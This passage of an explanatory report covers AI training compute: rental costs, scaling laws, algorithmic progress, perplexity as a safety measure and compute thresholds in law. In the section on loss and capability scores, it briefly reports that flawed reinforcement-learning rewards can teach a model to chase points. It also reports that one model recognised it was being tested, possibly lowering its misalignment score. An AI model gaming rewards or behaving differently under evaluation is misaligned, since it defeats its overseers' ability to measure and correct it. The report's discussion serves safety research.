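| Ornn, 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | $230 million |
| Transaction index, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $192 million |
| Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $248 million |
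| Nebius on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | $316 million |

The highest price is 2.6 times the lowest, while lowering utilisation from 50% to 30% multiplies the cost by 1.7. Some of the spread in prices reflects different kinds of contract. SemiAnalysis says that most rentals are privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer, and that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. But Ornn's price rose 22% in a single month, so an estimate can be out of date before the developer signs a contract.

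Pricing a run by the chip-hour also assumes that someone will rent out 50,000 H100s for only 58 days. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64, and it reports that clusters of 50 MW or more usually go to AI companies on four- or five-year contracts. Even a one-year contract at $2.74 per chip-hour would cost the developer $1.2 billion, and the run would use 16% of that time. The cost of the run would then depend on how much the developer could use the chips for the rest of the year.

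The operation count doesn't determine which chip is cheapest either. These are 정's prices for three chips in September, applied to the same run at 40% utilisation:

| Chip | Chip-hours | Per chip-hour | Rent for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 70 million | $3.28 | $230 million |
| H200 | 70 million | $4.56 | $320 million |
| B200 | 31 million | $6.75 | $208 million |

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, so a training run limited by arithmetic would gain little from the extra $90 million. The B200's advantage over the H100 would disappear if its utilisation were 36% instead of 40%.

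Energy also varies with the chip. SemiAnalysis equates 100 MW with about 48,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kW each. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on GB300s would use about 64 GWh, a third less than on H100s. At the 21% that Reflection AI reached with Beam on those chips, it would use about 122 GWh.

The run would take 58 days only if the job never stopped. At Beam's 77% goodput it would take 76 days, and at 90%, which Meta exceeded for Llama 3, it would take 65. The error in the operation count is often minor by comparison. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 6ND rule missed about 7% in attention work, and an error of that size would add four days here.

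The estimate is still good enough for early sizing, when few other figures are available. Before writing any training code, the team knows that the run will take tens of thousands of H100s about two months and that the site will need tens of megawatts. An error of 50% in either direction wouldn't lead anyone to reserve 5,000 chips or 500,000. The team can also see that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only a tenth of the chip-hours.

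### Spending outside the final run

Companies use less than half of their research compute for the final training run that produces a released model. The rest goes to running smaller-scale experiments, generating synthetic data, testing whether a planned run will work, and training models they never release.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, when it rented nearly all of its chips. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion. Serving users cost another $1.8 billion, nearly four times as much as the final runs. The $1.8 billion probably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

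The $5 billion depends on a guess about how many years the research compute cost was spread over. Journalists had seen investor documents that listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. If the period was three years, final runs took about 8% of the total, and if the $1 billion was the full cost for 2024, they took about 12%. The documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* adds in a note that the categories themselves are unclear.

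The estimate for final runs is no more certain. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the group, Epoch estimated the cost from the cluster instead of an operation count, because it had better evidence about the hardware. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, but the share for final runs could easily be half or double the published figure.

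Two Chinese companies have since disclosed better spending data, as required for their January 2026 listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the disclosures with their own estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
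|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share comes largely from its Hailuo video models. One of them, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and without the Hailuo family the share drops to about 12%. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from others which ideas work. They draw no firm conclusion, because they have only three companies and the margins of error are so wide.

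At these shares, a company that spends $192 million on final runs would spend about $0.85 billion to $2 billion on research and development compute in total. The shares cover all the models a company released over about a year, so they give a rough guide to its yearly budget but don't show how much experimentation any one model needed.

The shares are also in dollars, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations. Research tends to have lower utilisation, with more failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's other research had half the utilisation of its final runs, then final runs accounted for 9.6% of the money but about 18% of the operations.

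The same effect can make post-training much slower than its operation count suggests. Suppose the developer follows the run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, which adds 10% to the operations. Utilisation is low in this stage because the model spends much of it generating text. At 10% utilisation, the stage would take 28 million chip-hours, adding 40% to the chip time. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 1%, the stage would take 281 million chip-hours, four times as many as the main run.

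Because serving runs at lower utilisation than training, its chip-hours catch up with the training run's sooner than the operation counts suggest. With 10²⁶ FLOP, a model with 500 billion active parameters can be trained on about 33 trillion tokens. Serving takes a third as many operations per token, so it would match the training run's operations after 100 trillion tokens. If utilisation is 40% in training and 5% in serving, it would match the training run's chip-hours after only 12.5 trillion tokens.

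No comparable breakdown of OpenAI's spending has been published for 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The $192 million run would be 0.4% of the 2026 commitments.

### Operation counts and speed

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared models by operations, parameters and measured speed, and found that their ranking often depends on the measure. EfficientNets, a family of image models designed to use few operations, were among the most accurate for a given number of operations, but Swin Transformers, another family, were more accurate for a given speed.

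One reason is that some operations have to wait for others. Dehghani and colleagues compared a deep, 48-layer image model with a wide one that had fewer layers and larger matrices. The two needed about the same number of operations, and the deep model was the better choice by that measure. It had no clear advantage in speed, because a chip must finish each layer before starting the next but can do the work within a wide layer in parallel.

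Reducing the number of operations can make a model slower. Splitting a large matrix into several smaller ones can cut operations by up to 75%, but GPUs handle one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones. *The Framework Tax* (2023) also warns that operation counts often do not predict efficiency in practice.

These studies are old for this field, but the reasons they give still apply. They also show when an operation count is useful. Dehghani and colleagues ran one design, ViT-Base, on images cut into patches of different sizes. Smaller patches give the model more pieces to process.

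| Patch size | Parameters | Billion operations per image | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 86.5 million | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 million | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 million | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 million | 0.93 | 0.11 |

From the bottom row to the top, the number of operations increases 84-fold and the time 65-fold. Operations per millisecond differ by a factor of at most 1.6 between any two rows. A developer who has timed one model can therefore predict the speed of a similar one on the same hardware fairly well from its operation count. The parameter count would not help here, because the fastest version has the most parameters.

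### Operation counts and energy

Energy per answer can vary widely even when the model and the number of operations stay the same. The roofline limits above restrict an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B to 209 tokens per second for one user and 6,700 in total for a batch of 32. At those speeds and a constant 1.4 kilowatts, a 500-token answer of about 8 × 10¹² operations takes 0.93 watt-hours (Wh) for the single user and 0.03 Wh for each user in the batch.

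Published figures vary for this reason and because researchers count different equipment. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, cite two sets of measurements of Llama 3.1 70B that differ by a factor of six, from about 580 to 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour. Estimates from hardware specifications and model size differ even more. A 2023 estimate put a ChatGPT prompt at around 3 Wh. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, which assumed newer chips and a smaller model, was about 0.3 Wh.

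Google measured its own service instead. The team recorded the power going into the machines that ran the Gemini assistant, including the smaller models that classify and route prompts, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025, the result was 0.24 Wh:

| Component | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 Wh |
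| Idle machines kept ready for peaks and failures | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |

The team also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, to match the way most benchmarks work. Counting only the AI chips reduces 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.7. Using only the most efficient tenth of data centres, where the chips were presumably busier, reduces it to 0.10 Wh, a further factor of 1.4. None of these figures includes training, users' devices or the networks outside Google's data centres.

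To get the median of 0.24 Wh, Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The figure is therefore a fair description of a typical prompt but a poor basis for planning a power supply. Multiplying it by 100 million prompts a day gives 24 MWh, or 1 MW on average, but a service of that size would probably need more because the mean is likely to be well above the median.

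These figures also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to changes in the models and 1.4 to keeping the machines busier. An energy estimate based on a year-old model could therefore have been more than ten times too high, even if it included every part of the service.

### What to measure for each decision

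Once the team has working code and some hardware, it can replace most of the estimates above with measurements. The right measurement depends on the decision the team has to make.

A team can predict when a training run will finish by counting the steps it completes per day, excluding any that are lost in restarts. If the run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 33 trillion tokens in batches of 32 million, it needs about 1.03 million steps, or 17,800 a day for 58 days. If it averages 14,000 a day over the first two weeks, the whole run will take about 74 days at that rate. The team can predict this delay without knowing whether low utilisation or crashes caused it.

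Step counts can mislead when the training method changes. Dehghani and colleagues point out that some methods do several rounds of work within a single counted step. They also show that settings which make a model improve faster at first can leave it worse at the end. To compare two methods, a team should therefore measure how long each takes to reach the required quality.

A team deciding how many chips a service needs should measure tokens per second at the longest delay users will accept. Suppose the service must generate a million tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B. An operation count combined with the 40% utilisation of a training run gives an estimate of 40 H100s. With texts of 8,192 tokens, the memory limit from the roofline calculation raises the estimate to about 400, and a real system would need more.

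The measurement must include the delay because providers can trade it against cost by changing the batch size. Dwarkesh Patel mentions coding assistants with a fast mode that produces tokens at 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. Such a mode needs more chips to produce the same number of tokens.

To plan a site's power supply, the team needs the energy per task, including the energy used by idle machines and cooling. It should measure this over at least a day of real traffic, as Google did, and use the mean. It also needs the peak power, because the site must be able to meet demand in the busiest hour.

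Cost per completed task is a better basis for choosing between models than price per token, because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. SemiAnalysis reports paying about $5 per million tokens on average for its own use of AI tools. At that price, a model that uses 400,000 tokens per attempt costs $2 per attempt. If it succeeds in 40% of attempts, each completed task costs $5. A model at twice the price per token that uses 300,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $3.33 per completed task. If a person also has to check every attempt, at $10 each, the cost per completed task rises to $30 for the first model and about $14 for the second.

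## Training compute and what a model can do

Laws that set compute thresholds use a model's training operation count as a sign of its capability. This works well for models of similar design and age, because those trained with more compute usually predict text better and score higher on tests. The relationship is much weaker between models of different designs or years. GPT-5, for example, is more capable than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

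### Scaling laws

During pretraining, developers judge a model by its loss on text it hasn't seen. This loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%.

A scaling law relates loss to the resources that went into training. In their 2020 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by about 11%, provided the developer divided the compute well between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the Chinchilla paper, fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

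loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor, because even a perfect model couldn't know exactly which word a writer would choose next. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives:

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.01 | 0.32 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 | 0.23 |
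| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 0.16 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor. A developer can therefore fit a curve to small runs and forecast the loss of a much larger one, although the constants hold only for Hoffmann's data and way of splitting text into tokens.

Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta forecast its score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two steps. It first trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP and related their compute to the probability they gave to correct answers. It then related that probability to the share of questions that models got right, adding results from its older Llama 2 models. The forecast extrapolated across nearly four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly below the 405B model's actual score.

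Performance on a single task is harder to forecast than average performance across many tasks. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated scores to models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. A regulator who worries about one skill, such as finding software flaws, has to work with the larger error.

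Comparing models from different years makes compute look more important than it is, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, and developers improved their methods and data over the same period. A simple correlation between compute and capability therefore includes the effect of those improvements. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* tests six forecasting methods on 38 models, some starting from compute and others from a model's release date. For its forecasts of frontier models, Apollo used a release-date method that needs no compute figure.

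### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress means any improvement in method that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers have measured it in several ways and got different results.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on standard text datasets. They fitted a scaling law with extra terms that let each parameter and each token count for more over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months.

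Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They used the earlier paper to estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a factor of ten. Published results on other innovations added less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so large models gained far more from the switch than small ones. With the switch included, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

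A later paper by Ho and others, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses benchmark scores instead of loss. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, choosing the values that best fit the published scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The paper's estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Part of the difference may be that benchmark scores are measured on finished models and so reflect post-training improvements, which pretraining loss does not.

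| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | at most about 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, including the gain that grows with scale | 2.2-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Dario Amodei, early 2025 | about 4-fold |

The last row is a rough figure from Anthropic's chief executive, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. It describes the fall in training cost, so it may include the effect of cheaper hardware.

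"Effective compute" is an attempt to correct operation counts for this progress. An analyst multiplies a model's training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than plain compute but much harder to measure. Take a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a reference date three years earlier, and the 2024 estimate with its confidence interval:

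| Compute needed halves every | Gain over three years | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6-fold | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 8 months | 23-fold | 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 5 months | 147-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

A company might know its operation count to within 30%, but the corrected figure is uncertain by a factor of about 25. Gundlach and colleagues found that the right multiplier also depends on the size of the model and on the older design used as the reference, which adds to the uncertainty. An industry average may also be wrong for any one company, since the best methods are often unpublished.

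### Post-training and GPT-5

Post-training can change what a model does with relatively few operations. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as using five to 20 times the training compute would. They wrote this before the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering.

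OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute, because OpenAI had found that extra post-training on a smaller model was more effective than a larger pretraining run. OpenAI hasn't published a total for either model. The chip numbers and training times Epoch assumed in its cost estimate for GPT-4.5 imply between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

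Loss figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 fit this account. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his AI Substack, thezvi, that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. But the figures don't show how much compute either model took, and with better methods OpenAI could have matched GPT-4's loss using far fewer operations.

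The timing of faster progress also suggests that post-training contributes to it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single score, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The best overall score began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous author shows that only OpenAI's scores began rising faster then. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, as nostalgebraist suspects, each company gained a similar amount when it adopted the technique. Others attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI tools that help with research.

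### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". The student learns from worked answers that it couldn't have produced itself, so it can acquire some of the teacher's ability with far less compute.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with about 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned one copy on 800,000 examples that its own larger models had helped to produce, and this copy solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a demanding US mathematics exam for school students. Another copy, trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, solved 47.0%.

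If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, the 6ND rule gives about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the fine-tuning. Alibaba had pretrained the student on 18 trillion tokens, using 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so distillation added about 0.1% to the student's training compute. This total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model was trained on another model's output. In 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report by SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had used an unreleased model, Claude 3.5 Opus, to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei later denied that Anthropic had trained Sonnet this way.

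Whole companies can benefit from others' work too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind US developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Besides distilling US models, Chinese developers copy efficiency gains that US companies have already proved and reuse the same training tasks.

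### Reasoning at inference time

A developer can also use more compute when the model answers, without changing the model. The developer can let the model write a longer chain of thought, or have it attempt a problem many times and select the best answer.

In 2024, OpenAI tested this on that year's AIME with o1, its first reasoning model. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, solved 12% of the problems.

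| Method | Problems solved by o1 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 74% |
| The most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
| The best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a learned scoring function | 93% |

The gap between GPT-4o and o1 includes the effect of extra training. The gains within the table come from using more compute on each question, with o1's training compute unchanged. For each question, 1,000 attempts take about 1,000 times as many operations as one.

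A training total therefore doesn't show how much compute a user will use for each answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10²⁴ FLOP of training in one that compensates with extra compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, and the actual trade-off probably varies a great deal between tasks. For example, generating several answers and taking the most common one works for a maths problem with a single correct result but doesn't help much with writing an essay.

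### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Cohere's policy primer, she argues that more compute doesn't guarantee more capability, because data quality, post-training and architecture also matter. She also argues that greater capability doesn't necessarily mean greater risk, because risk also depends on what is in the training data, where people use the model and how much safety work the developer has done.

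Cohere illustrates the first part with image recognition. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs. Cohere also lists small language models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters.

The comparison with Falcon is weaker than it looks because it is based on parameter counts. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute. The difference in compute is still good evidence for Hooker's argument, and since the models came out less than a year apart, it shows how much data and methods can matter.

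Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper misrepresents what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should be a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and the results of evaluations should then determine which safety measures the developer needs. Compute suits this role because a company can estimate it before training and an outsider can verify it. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold also gets a weaker model, if its methods are the same.

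Using a compute threshold as an initial filter answers part of the critique. If the filter catches a harmless model, the company has to notify the authorities and run some tests, and may have no further obligations. But a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold never gets a closer look. Heim and Koessler accept that such models can exist and that better algorithms will make them more common. They expected this change to be gradual and recommended updating the thresholds and adding other measures as it happened.

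### Anthropic's runs below 10²⁶ FLOP

In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most Claude models released that year, including ones that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less.

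McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and didn't say what he counted. A model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would be below 10²⁶ if only pretraining is counted, but above it if both are. "Most" also allows exceptions, and no outsider has confirmed the claim.

It does fit what Anthropic had said before. In a message that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic also uses other chips.

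Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper, wrote at the same time that total training compute now reflects a model's capability much less well than its pretraining loss does, because algorithms have improved so fast. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a minority of research compute, which is consistent with Kaplan's view. A company's total compute may therefore be a better guide to what it can build next than the compute used to train its latest model.

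### Perplexity as a shared measure

If better methods have made operation counts less informative, an alternative is to measure how well the pretrained model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that reports one such measure, log-perplexity, for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes it as a shared measure. He wants developers to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can better understand and monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't propose a first limit or a date.

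GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models have since scored below 0.8. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, so he wants a limit that doesn't depend on testing for a known ability.

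Unlike an operation count, perplexity reflects algorithmic progress. If a new method lets a model predict text better with the same compute, perplexity falls, and nobody has to estimate an efficiency multiplier. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning starts.

Pachocki lists four problems with it. The first is that results are hard to compare between companies, which use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 200 and predict the file equally well, though the first appears 20% better. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting loss per byte instead. Microsoft could give a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base only because it uses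 OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and it doesn't capture advances outside pretraining. Pachocki names chain-of-thought reasoning as the main example.

His last concern is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. As models approach it, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability. Estimates of the lowest loss vary even for a single set of experiments. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted Hoffmann's data and estimated it at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The new estimate is higher than the loss the original formula predicts for 10²⁶ FLOP.

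### Loss and capability scores

Kaplan tested perplexity against capability scores in his reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and set both companies' figures beside AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 reports the values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
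| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses come from different test data, so they can be compared only within a company. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

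Any measure taken at one stage of training can miss gains made at another. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly identical loss, which suggests that they had the same pretrained model or very similar ones. If so, counting only pretraining operations, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would give both about the same compute. Adding the later stages helps less than one might expect, because a sum counts every operation equally, whichever stage it belongs to. Reinforcement learning might have added only 10% to o1's total, for example, even though it led to a larger gain in capability than the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

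Loss still tracks capability fairly well when post-training changes less. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
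| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

When the models are sorted by loss, only the August model is out of order. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The same fall in loss doesn't always correspond to the same number of points, though. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, they found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

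*gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that the acceleration came after OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research on much larger hardware. Pachocki likewise credits mostly long-term research and investment in compute, and gives a smaller part to AI's own contributions. If gw is right, additional compute produced part of the fall in loss, and the link between compute and loss is stronger than Anthropic's account suggests. OpenAI's loss figures alone can't settle this, because they come without operation counts.

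Kaplan's other objections concern what would happen if loss were used as a limit. A developer could make its loss look worse, without weakening the finished model, by changing how training ends or adding a second training objective. It would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. Operation counts have an advantage here because, although a developer can leave operations out of the count, actually using fewer normally means accepting a weaker model or finding a better method.

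A limit on pretraining could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan considers this riskier, because a flaw in how a training task awards points can teach a model to pursue points rather than the task's intended goal. He offers some early evidence from automated tests of four Claude models that went through post-training together. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have lowered its score.

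According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, Kaplan proposes replacing a single limit on loss with a combination that includes capability scores after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

Capability scores also have problems. Epoch AI warns that its index has the same limits as the benchmarks it uses, and that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks without improving it generally. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, an entry in an online reference guide, says Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. A developer can get a capability score only after it has trained the model.

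## Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have kept using operation counts to decide which models carry extra duties, largely because a company can estimate its count before training starts. They usually set the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and some also consider the company's revenue so that the heaviest duties fall on large developers.

### The rules at the end of 2026

| Rule | What it counts | Later fine-tuning | Company test | What crossing the line triggers |
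|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties apply since August 2025) | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Counts if the provider does it; a separate rule covers other companies | None | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Counts | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A report on each new model and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework |
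| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 (in force from January 2027) | As in California | Counts | $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| South Korea's AI decree (in force since January 2026) | At least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, plus criteria on how advanced and risky the system is | The count is "cumulative" | None for these duties | Risk assessment and reduction over the system's life, with results sent to the science ministry |
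| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not addressed | None | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |

Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal rules.

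The EU's threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is a tenth of the others. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU threshold and below the rest. Many of the Claude models of 2026 are also in this range, if McCandlish's statement about their training compute is right and they took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

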